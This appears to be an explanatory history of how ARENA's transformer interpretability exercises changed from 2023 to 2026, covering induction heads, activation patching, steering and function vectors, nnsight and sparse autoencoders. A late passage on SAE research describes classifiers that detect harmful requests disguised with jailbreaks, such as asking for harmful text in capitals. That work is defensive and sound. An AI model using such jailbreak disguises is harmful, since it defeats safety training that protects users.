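# How ARENA's Transformer Interpretability Chapter Changed, 2023 to 2026

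## The chapter as taught in 2023

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Chapter 1 of its course covers transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines that field as reverse-engineering a network from its learned weights into algorithms a person can understand. The exercises are free online, and many people use them without attending the bootcamp. Participants in AI Safety Montréal's course *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, for example, work through ARENA's materials on 14 Saturdays from November 2026 to March 2027. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026) rated working through them alone 9/10 for usefulness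 and enjoyment, but found it isolating at times.

Each run of the in-person programme has a version number. The first had five full-time participants. ARENA 2.0 lasted six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, and ARENA's call for the ninth run gives its dates as 5 October to 6 November 2026. ARENA 2.0 had its own code repository, but later runs kept using the one called ARENA_3.0, so that name does not identify a particular year's material. For example, ARENA's summary of the repository includes a chapter on evaluating language models, which the organisers had ruled out as a taught topic for the third run.

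### Where the material came from

*ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's impact report on the second run, traces the curriculum to a Redwood Research bootcamp, a deep learning curriculum by the alignment researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback from ARENA's first run. The first run had borrowed heavily from the bootcamp and Hilton's curriculum.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, designed the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) to teach the engineering skills that alignment research needs. Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered about 20 people three weeks of teaching in January 2022. Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* reported that 28 took part and announced a larger run for that August. At the time, Redwood had no plans for a third. Callum McDougall, who went on to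 run ARENA and write much of its material, attended the second MLAB and quit his job afterwards to work on alignment. For ARENA, he kept MLAB's emphasis on exercises over reading and doubled the length.

Hilton's curriculum is a sequence of papers and exercises for people who already know the basics of deep learning. In its interpretability exercise, the learner finds "induction heads" in the language model GPT-2. This is also the central exercise of ARENA's compulsory days. Wang soon used ARENA's material on induction heads to do Hilton's exercise, and reports in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* that it took about eight hours, most of them spent on that material.

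Nanda was the third source of material, and probably the largest for Chapter 1. He had left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, and he published his tools and tutorial notebooks openly. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall credits MLAB with most of the opening chapter on neural-network basics and Nanda's notebooks with several sections of the transformers chapter. McDougall usually took an existing notebook, reproduced its results over an intense weekend, and then turned his notes into exercises, with a hint wherever he had got stuck.

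McDougall also said he preferred topics that were active areas of research, taught both an idea and a coding skill, and needed little computing power. He left out causal tracing, an influential method for locating where a model processes a fact, partly because few people were still working on it. A course that favors active research areas should change as researchers move to new topics.

### Four fixed days and four free ones

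In its April 2023 call for applicants, ARENA planned nine days for the chapter and six for reinforcement learning. When the programme ran, it had eight days on the chapter and seven on reinforcement learning. According to ARENA's summary of the 2.0 repository, four of the chapter's eight days were compulsory and four were optional.

Students began the compulsory days by building a transformer from scratch. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position predicts the next token. It keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

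Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a "query" and compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one. The comparison yields weights that add up to one, and the head brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. GPT-2 small, which most of the exercises and demonstrations use, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit is a set of components, such as heads, that together carry out a recognisable computation, though Nanda concedes that the term is fuzzy.

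For the last four days participants chose among further exercise sets:

- **Indirect object identification.** Participants trace how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Redwood Research had published the underlying paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, in November 2022.
- **Bracket classification.** A small transformer judges strings of brackets, and participants work out how it decides whether every bracket has a partner.
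- **Modular arithmetic.** Participants recover the algorithm by which a small transformer adds two numbers and takes the remainder.
- **Superposition.** Participants reproduce Anthropic's 2022 results on how a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The call for applicants described the options as two-day projects. At that pace a participant would have finished about two of the four, so two people in the same programme could have studied rather different things. The call also linked to a finished notebook on the indirect object identification paper, so ARENA had exercises on it within six months of the paper's publication.

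### Reading and editing a model with TransformerLens

The compulsory days also introduced TransformerLens, Nanda's library for looking inside language models. He wrote it out of frustration with the open-source tools available outside the large laboratories, and modelled its core on Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic. The library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows its two basic operations.

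With caching, a single command runs the model on a text and returns the logits along with every activation, meaning every intermediate number the network computed. For a sentence of 33 tokens, the stored attention weights of the first layer form a block of 12 × 33 × 33 numbers, with one table for each of the 12 heads and a weight in each table for every pair of positions.

The other is editing. TransformerLens places a "hook point" around each activation, where the user can attach a function. When the model reaches that point, the function receives the current value and can return a different one for the model to use instead. In Nanda's example, the function sets the output of one first-layer head's value computation to zero. The model's average prediction error on the sentence (its loss) rises from 4.00 to 5.45, so the head was helping the model predict that sentence.

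The library loads more than 40 models into a nearly uniform format, so an analysis written for one often runs on another with only the model name changed. According to Nanda's notebook, the library could not yet split a model across several GPUs, as models above roughly 7 billion parameters require.

### Finding an induction head

Induction heads make a good first exercise because a learner can predict exactly what the heads should do, which is continue repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in an article, then at the next "Michael" an induction head attends to the earlier "Jordan" and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next.

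To isolate this behaviour, the TransformerLens notebook repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens once, giving 100 positions. Position 60 then holds the same token as position 10. An induction head at position 60 attends to position 11, just after the earlier copy, and promotes the token there. Position 61 holds that same token, so the prediction is correct.

This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at position 11 attends to position 10 and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at position 11. In the later layer, the induction head at position 60 uses its own token to form a query that matches positions just after earlier copies of that token. The key at position 11 now carries the matching information, so the head attends there. Position 10 holds the same token as position 60, but its key doesn't match because it describes the token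 at position 9. ARENA's exercise uses a two-layer model, the smallest in which this can occur.

The distance between the two positions is 60 − 11 = 49, and it is the same all the way through the second half. This gives a simple score. Write A(p, q) for the weight that a head at position p gives to position q; then

induction score = average of A(p, p − 49) over the positions p in the repeated half.

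A perfect induction head scores 1. At position 60, a head that attended equally to all 60 available positions would give position 11 a weight of 1/60, or less than 0.02. Nanda computed the score for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, averaging over ten random sequences, and head 5 of layer 5 scored extremely high.

The test uses random tokens because ordinary English contains many other clues to the next word. In a random sequence, only the repetition helps, so the model's loss is very high for the first 50 tokens and drops abruptly when they start to repeat. The score measures only where a head attends. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, calls this attention pattern "prefix matching" and defines an induction head as one that both shows this pattern and promotes the token it attends to. Researchers still use the test. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a training method designed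 to discourage this kind of copying cut performance on repeated random tokens by 66%, and a stricter variant cut it by 89%.

### Indirect object identification and patching

An induction head is a circuit of two parts. The exercises on indirect object identification took participants to a circuit of 26 heads in seven categories. In this task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, the notebook McDougall started from, breaks the circuit's work into three steps: find the names, find which name occurs twice, and predict the other one.

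Nanda measures success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averages about 3.5 over eight prompts, which makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's prediction that a name should come next.

Activation patching then shows where the model keeps the information it needs. The method takes two nearly identical prompts. In the clean one Mary hands over a bottle of milk, so the answer is "John"; in the corrupted one John hands it over, so the answer is "Mary". Taking "John" as correct in both cases, the logit difference is 4.28 on the clean prompt and −2.74 on the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and computes

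recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A recovery of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Repeating the replacement at every layer and position shows where it matters. In the early layers, it works only at the second mention of a name, the one place where the prompts differ. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final position, so in later layers the replacement works there instead.

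Patching the residual stream in this way alters everything downstream of it. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, so it can show which heads feed into which others. McDougall spent most of his coding time for this set on variants of path patching, some of which grew complicated. He therefore started with the simplest case, the direct path from a component to the final residual stream, and built up to reproducing the paper's results for a minimal circuit. The ARENA version was more demanding for readers than Nanda's notebook, which he had described as a quick search for suggestive evidence that skimped on rigour.

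McDougall (2023) published a series of small puzzles, *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, as a companion to the chapter. In each, solvers had to explain how a small transformer trained on one task worked. The July 2023 model recognised palindromes. Later models found the first character in a string that had not yet repeated, added numbers, sorted lists, kept running totals and, in January, dealt with Caesar ciphers. The puzzles were meant to give practice with standard tools, not to produce new discoveries. *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* reused the palindrome model and had solvers fill in the weights of one attention head by hand. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series running in 2026, credits McDougall's series as its inspiration.

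### What participants thought of it

ARENA 2.0 ended with an exit survey, in which most questions got 16 answers. On a scale of 1 to 10, the transformers chapter had a median score of 9 for intellectual challenge and 9 for well-structured material. The medians were 7 and 6 for reinforcement learning, and 7 and 5 for training at scale, a four-day chapter on running large models across many processors.

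O'Rourke and McDougall attribute the gap largely to fewer people having tested the two later chapters beforehand. Some participants also complained that the later material relied on ready-made libraries that hid the details they had come to learn. The organisers decided to break up the training-at-scale chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere.

These ratings come from about 16 people who had competed for a place, and nobody tested their skills before and after. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged this problem and wanted future runs to use measures other than self-report. In its report on the seventh run, ARENA still relied on participants' assessments of their own skills, which it called an imperfect measure. The final projects are somewhat better evidence. One group investigated how a maze-solving network comes to pursue the wrong goal, and another looked for "truth directions"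 inside GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. But the organisers picked those examples because they were impressive.

A little evidence also comes from outside the programme. Nanda was then mentoring a cohort in SERI MATS, a research training scheme that shared offices with ARENA, and 6 of the cohort's 15 members named the ARENA material among their three most helpful resources. They were new to the field the chapter covers, and the chapter drew on their mentor's notebooks, so the figure is better evidence of the chapter's value to future interpretability researchers than of its value to people heading for other kinds of safety work.

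### Too much interpretability

That narrowness concerned the organisers as well. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that mechanistic interpretability had taken up a very large share of the course's time on alignment research, and that the course "could be a lot more balanced". They thought there were good reasons for its prominence: experiments give quick feedback, beginners don't need deep prior knowledge or much computing power, there are many open problems, and the work conveys many of the hardest parts of alignment research. But they also suspected that its popularity reinforced itself, with new researchers choosing interpretability partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it.

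They promised that the course would give more room to techniques that use a model's internals for something beyond explanation, such as inference-time intervention, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. They also promised more attention to other research agendas, including adversarial training and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check), mainly through the projects and paper replications at the end. O'Rourke and McDougall did not write exercises on adversarial attacks, evaluations or oversight for the third run, because they wanted to work with specialists first and worried that good public teaching material on any of these subjects might also help people who were simply trying to make AI more capable.

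## Steering, function vectors and nnsight in 2024

In November 2023, ARENA invited applications for its third run, a four-week programme starting in January 2024. It dropped the word "mechanistic" from the title of Chapter 1, which became "Transformers & Interpretability". ARENA didn't explain the new title, but said that the chapter would branch into areas better described as "model internals", such as recent work on steering vectors. In its report on the fourth run, ARENA called the week "Transformers & Mechanistic Interpretability" again.

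Steering vectors were the only new topic of the seven the call listed. The other six were building your own GPT-2, training transformers and sampling text from them, TransformerLens, in-context learning and induction heads, indirect object identification, and superposition.

The chapter shrank from eight days to five, although ARENA had promised a "much more extensive" chapter in its call. ARENA's summary of the ARENA_3.0 repository lists two compulsory exercise sets, followed by six optional ones that participants could take in any order. ARENA weakly recommended indirect object identification for experimentalists, superposition for theorists, and function vectors for engineers. Each optional set was still meant to take two days, so most participants in London probably finished only one or two. People studying online had no time limit, so they could use more of the new material.

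O'Rourke and McDougall had worried that interpretability crowded out other alignment research. The interpretability chapter took eight of about 30 working days in ARENA 2.0 and five of 20 in ARENA 3.0, so its share hardly changed as the programme shrank. Its share fell to one week in five in ARENA 4.0, which added a week on evaluating language models.

### Steering a model by adding a vector

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, the experimenter adds a vector to one of its activations:

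h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation, often the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The vector v is the direction of the change, and the number α sets its strength. The later layers use h′ instead of h. The addition takes one line of code, so the methods differ mainly in how they find v.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at the same layer each time, and used the difference as the steering vector v. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. In GPT2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

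The method needs only two prompts, but it has drawbacks. When Turner and colleagues used it to make the language model OPT less toxic, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of how unnatural the text was rose from 8.9 to 13.8. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reports that vectors from a single pair don't work consistently across different behaviours or prompts. Its method averages the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

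Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with the outputs of individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and paired each with true and false answers. For every head, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. The intervention changes only the most accurate heads. For each, it computes

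x′ = x + ασθ,

where x is the head's output, θ is its "truthful" direction, and σ is the amount by which its outputs usually vary along that direction. So σθ takes the place of v, and heads with more variable outputs get a larger push. The model applies the change again for every token it generates.

In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness on the test from 32.5% to 65.1%. But stronger interventions made the answers less helpful, and a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the intervention does to the model's internal representations. ARENA used the term "model internals" to draw roughly this distinction between using activations to control a model and explaining how it works.

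### Function vectors, step by step

In ARENA's main exercises on this subject, v represents a task. The exercises follow *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, October 2023). They were probably ready for the January 2024 run, and were certainly public later that year, when Ben Adeola (2024) credited ARENA for the code in a talk at the Conf42 Python conference.

The starting point is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "old: young, awake: asleep, future: past, joy:", a capable model answers with the opposite of joy. The first experiment tests whether some activation holds the task itself, separately from the words in the examples:

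1. Run the model on many prompts of this kind and record the hidden state, meaning the residual stream after a chosen layer, at the last token of each.
2. Average these states. The last token of a single prompt also carries information about that prompt's own answer, as Ben Adeola explained, while the average should keep mainly what the prompts share, which is the task of giving an opposite.
3. Give the model a new word with no examples, such as "encode:", and add the average at the last token of the same layer.
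4. Count how often the model now produces the correct antonym, and compare this with its accuracy when nothing is added.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adding the average at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. That is high for a prompt that doesn't mention opposites, but the model was still wrong about three-quarters of the time.

To find a better vector, Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on the correct prompts. The head's effect is

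P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it).

This is activation patching, except that the inserted value is an average over many runs. Participants may have seen activation patching in the exercises on indirect object identification. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the ten strongest of GPT-J's 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task.

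They then tested the vectors on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The results below are average percentages of correct answers.

| Model and what was added | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, averaged hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
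| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples. They measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers, and accuracy on all questions could be lower. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

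These results have not held for language models in general. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports tests of function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The effects varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. A participant who reproduces the result in GPT-J may therefore find that the method fails on another model. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (2026), Pham, Segeler and colleagues found a way of choosing the heads that is faster and improves accuracy.

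### Why the exercises used nnsight

McDougall also wanted these exercises to introduce nnsight, much as the compulsory days had introduced TransformerLens. Nnsight came from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, and five people worked on both the function vectors paper and the nnsight paper. McDougall could ask them questions as he wrote. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) thank him for his tutorial. These connections may have influenced his choice of topic, though he didn't give them as a reason.

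The original TransformerLens rebuilds each language model in a standard form. Nnsight wraps the existing model without changing it, so it works with any network written in PyTorch, the software researchers use to build most such models. But the user has to know each model's layout. A layer called `transformer.h[9]` in GPT-J is `model.layers[9]` in Llama, whereas TransformerLens gives both the same name.

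Converting a model to the standard form also takes time. On the same machine, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 20.6 seconds to load the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with TransformerLens and 6.0 seconds with nnsight. Once the model was loaded, activation patching took about a third of a second with either. They concluded that people working on their own machines should choose based on features and ease of use.

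The libraries also run code differently. In TransformerLens, a user's function runs when the model reaches the hook point. With nnsight, the user writes the reads and edits inside a block of Python code, and the model runs only when the block ends. Until then, the library only records the instructions as a graph, so a line that appears to read a number has not read it yet, which takes some getting used to. The user has to mark any value they want afterwards with `.save()`, or it is lost.

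McDougall turned this feature into an exercise. He had first planned for participants to extract the averaged vector in one run of the model and insert it in another. Then he realised that nnsight could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to clarify the difference for himself. In the finished exercises, participants write the two-step version and then combine the steps. In the combined version, the prompts with examples and those without go through the model together. At the chosen layer, nnsight averages the states of the first group and adds the result to those of the second, and the run continues. The vector can only affect layers that have not yet run, so a vector read at layer 12 cannot change layer 5 in the same run.

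Because nnsight records the plan first, it can also send the experiment elsewhere to run. Adding `remote=True` sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded on its own machines. Many people can use the same copy of a model, since each person's edits apply only to their own experiment. Sending the request adds a roughly constant delay, but in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, running remotely was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more, because the user didn't have to load them.

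They built the service because interpretability research was lagging behind the models. In their survey, 60.6% of interpretability papers since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much better open models were available. Most of ARENA's exercises also used weak models, either GPT-2 small or tiny models trained on one task.

NDIF can only run models that it hosts, and it gives no access to the internals of closed models such as GPT-4. *Steering & function vectors*, an anonymous study group's guide to the exercises, advises readers to request a key and check that GPT-J is online before they start. Without NDIF, running GPT-J takes about 12 GB of memory. Readers need their own GPU for the last part of the set, on steering GPT2-XL, because NDIF doesn't host that model.

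TransformerLens has since moved towards nnsight's approach. Its developers had to reimplement each new architecture by hand, which took more and more work as architectures multiplied. Version 3.0 introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the version of a model published on Hugging Face and uses an adapter to give its parts standard names. It launched with support for 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0. By its own count, TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 families. The old way of loading models, which ARENA's 2023 exercises relied on, still works in version 3, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables* the next major version will remove it.

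### Choosing what to teach

By July 2024, McDougall had published his criteria for choosing exercises. He called function vectors a perfect example of a topic that teaches both theory and coding, because people learned nnsight along with the idea. He also thought libraries like nnsight could allow exercises that need more computing power.

He objected to causal tracing partly because few people were working on it. He also thought it would be unsatisfying to implement, because it required carefully following an exact algorithm and contained few distinctive ideas. The obvious model to use was Redwood's bracket classifier, but Redwood's work on it was very long and depended on features of that one model. These details suggest he may have meant causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing an explanation of a model's behaviour.

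Another topic seems to have disappeared without an explanation. The call for ARENA 3.0 promised exercises on "discovering latent knowledge", which means finding out from a model's activations what it represents as true, even when its answers are false. The July 2024 call for the fourth run included the topic again. But the report on that run doesn't mention such exercises, and neither does a version of the repository's summary from after ARENA added the evaluations chapter. ARENA probably never published them, although the summary doesn't name all six optional sets. In 2026, it released exercises on linear probes, which cover a related topic.

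### The interpretability week in ARENA 4.0

ARENA 4.0 ran from 2 September to 4 October 2024 with 33 participants, three times as many as the third run. Chloe Li led a new team and also updated the function vectors exercises. ARENA listed linear probes, sparse autoencoders and inference-time intervention among the interpretability week's topics. O'Rourke and McDougall had promised about a year earlier to cover techniques like inference-time intervention.

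At the end, participants rated their confidence in doing specific tasks from each compulsory week. They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's content on their own with ARENA's materials.

| Week | Confidence, out of 7 | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (optional) | not asked | 2.3 weeks |
| Interpretability | 5.64 | 3.7 weeks |
| Evaluating language models | 6.0 | 1.6 weeks |
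| Reinforcement learning | 5.44 | 3.2 weeks |

Interpretability had the longest estimate, so participants apparently thought that lectures, teaching assistants and pair work saved them the most time there. ARENA took the short estimate for evaluations as a sign that the week needed harder material, even though confidence was highest. The confidence scores are hard to compare between weeks because the tasks differed, and easier tasks can make people more confident. They also don't show whether the chapter had improved since 2023, because the ARENA 2.0 survey covered intellectual challenge and structure instead.

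## Sparse autoencoders in the course, from arrival to division

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The course had included SAE exercises for about nine months when ARENA 4.0 began in September 2024. They grew out of the 2023 exercises on superposition, the problem that SAEs address.

### Five features in two dimensions

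Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough for them to draw every weight. The input x is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one "feature", or property of the data. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The bias b is a constant added to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

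Suppose there are five features and h has two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a network whose features are nearly always present represents the two most important features and drops the rest. But when the features are equally important and each is present in only 5% of inputs, the network represents all five. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours.

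The drawback is interference. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and every direction has length 1, then each feature's entry in WᵀWx is the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of feature 1. The table shows how ReLU and the bias change these numbers.

| | Feature 1 | Its two neighbours | The other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
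| Bias of −0.31, then ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Directions of length 1.20, bias of −0.45, then ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative interference without lowering the correct output. A negative bias also removes the positive interference, but it lowers the correct output, so the network lengthens its directions to compensate. The last row is exact only for a feature at full strength. At strength 0.5, feature 1 would come out as 0.28. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained fell in between, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

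The outputs become inaccurate when features appear together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, with directions of length 1 and no bias, each comes out as only 0.19, while the absent feature between them comes out as 0.62. But if each of the five features has a 5% chance of appearing, two or more appear together in only about 2% of inputs. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rare. Without ReLU it never is, because interference always adds more error than representing the extra features removes.

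### The first SAE exercises

Superposition helps to explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used an SAE to look for directions with a single meaning instead. It has an encoder and a decoder:

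f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Here h is an activation vector from the model under study. The encoder turns it into a longer list f, whose entries are called latents, and the decoder rebuilds h by adding up dictionary vectors, the columns of W_d, in proportion to the latents. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

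*Towards Monosemanticity* was published on 4 October 2023 and credited Cunningham and colleagues with investigating the approach independently. McDougall released the first SAE exercises eight weeks later, on 29 November. SAEs had not been among the seven topics in the call for ARENA 3.0, which he had posted three weeks earlier. He could work quickly partly because he was extending the superposition exercises from the previous run, as he explained in the notes to *sae-exercises-mats*. Conversations with Nanda and other interpretability researchers had also persuaded him to release the set separately from the rest of the course.

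Students first trained an SAE on the toy model. The SAE received only the two numbers in h and had to find the five directions behind them. Students already knew those directions, so they could check the answer, which nobody can do with a real language model.

Training often fails at first because some latents die. A latent that is zero on every input receives no gradient through ReLU, so ordinary training can't revive it, and the SAE may end up with fewer than five working latents. Neuron resampling fixes this. The student's code periodically finds latents that have been inactive for many steps and resets their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructs badly, which probably contain a feature that no latent yet covers. In McDougall's demonstration, every copy of the SAE eventually recovered all five features.

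By 20 December, *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* had seven parts and better resampling code. Five parts were still about superposition and related theory. The seventh used an SAE trained on a real transformer. In it, students could find a latent that was active on an opening bracket after code for Django, a web framework, and that predicted the word "django".

### From toy models to published SAEs

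ARENA greatly expanded this material during its fourth run into two exercise sets, which McDougall announced on 13 October 2024. Set 1.3.1 kept the theory, including the geometry of superposition and SAEs in toy models. Set 1.3.2 was much larger and mostly about real language models. McDougall recommended it to most people as a self-contained introduction. He said it had five parts but described four: a shortened version of the toy models material, an introduction to interpreting SAEs, SAE circuits, and training and evaluation. The part on interpreting SAEs was by far the longest.

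It relied on SAEs that other people had already trained. SAELens, a library for loading, running and training SAEs, identifies many of them by the TransformerLens hook point they belong to. A problem in *Exercises*, a set of practice questions from outside ARENA, shows how the tools fit together:

1. TransformerLens runs GPT-2 small on "The president of the United States" and caches the activations.
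2. The student takes the residual stream at the last token, at the hook point `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`.
3. SAELens loads the SAE trained at that hook point and encodes the activation.
4. The student picks the five most active latents and looks up their numbers on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent.

Such a page is called a dashboard. It typically shows the passages on which a latent is most active and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers. ARENA's students rebuilt these parts themselves. To find the passages, one runs the SAE over a large body of text and keeps those where the latent's activation is highest. To find the effect on logits, one multiplies the latent's dictionary vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. McDougall had announced his own dashboard software, SAE-VIS, in March 2024.

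Students then returned to the indirect object identification circuit from earlier in the chapter and used attention SAEs, which are trained on the output of attention layers, to search for the latents that matter to the task. Patching shows which heads matter in that circuit, and an attention SAE can suggest what information those heads pass on, because it splits a layer's output into separate latents.

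The part on circuits covered how latents in different layers affect one another. One measure is the gradient of a later latent with respect to an earlier one. If it is 0.5, raising the earlier latent by 0.1 raises the later one by about 0.05. This estimate holds only for small changes on one prompt, because the layers in between contain non-linear steps, especially in the MLPs. These are the blocks of neurons that follow attention in each layer.

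An SAE reconstructs the activation it is given, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. If the attention weights are held fixed, one transcoder latent then has a linear influence on the input to another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (May 2024) reports that this makes it possible to find a circuit with one forward and one backward pass, without approximating any non-linear step. ARENA had exercises on transcoders by October of that year.

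Finally, students trained SAEs on four models, including Gemma 2B and OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Two common measures of an SAE are the average number of latents active per token and how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Neither shows whether the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues had long looked for a single number for judging whether an SAE was working, but hadn't found a satisfactory one.

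### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying how they work. On 26 March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. McDougall, a co-author, worked on training SAEs for chat models and on scoring how interpretable latents are, while three colleagues ran the paper's main comparison.

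They had reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already be useful for a task where success could be measured without referring to interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The training set had 4,046 examples. The test set had 3,850 from different sources, including new jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

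Smith and colleagues compared linear probes, which read the whole activation vector, with classifiers that read only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE classifiers to do better on the new data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. On layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Classifiers using a single latent could not fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

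Some of the loss occurred because the SAEs' reconstructions left out information that mattered for recognising unfamiliar requests. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on new data.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. An early classifier relied on a latent that seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues from the data, so the linear probe's success partly depended on the SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could uncover such patterns about as well. The paper did not rule out other uses for SAEs.

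Smith and colleagues likewise said that SAEs were worth keeping as a tool, especially for investigating mysterious behaviour. But they doubted that SAEs or related methods such as transcoders would transform interpretability, and suspected the field had invested too much in them.

### Was it a fair test?

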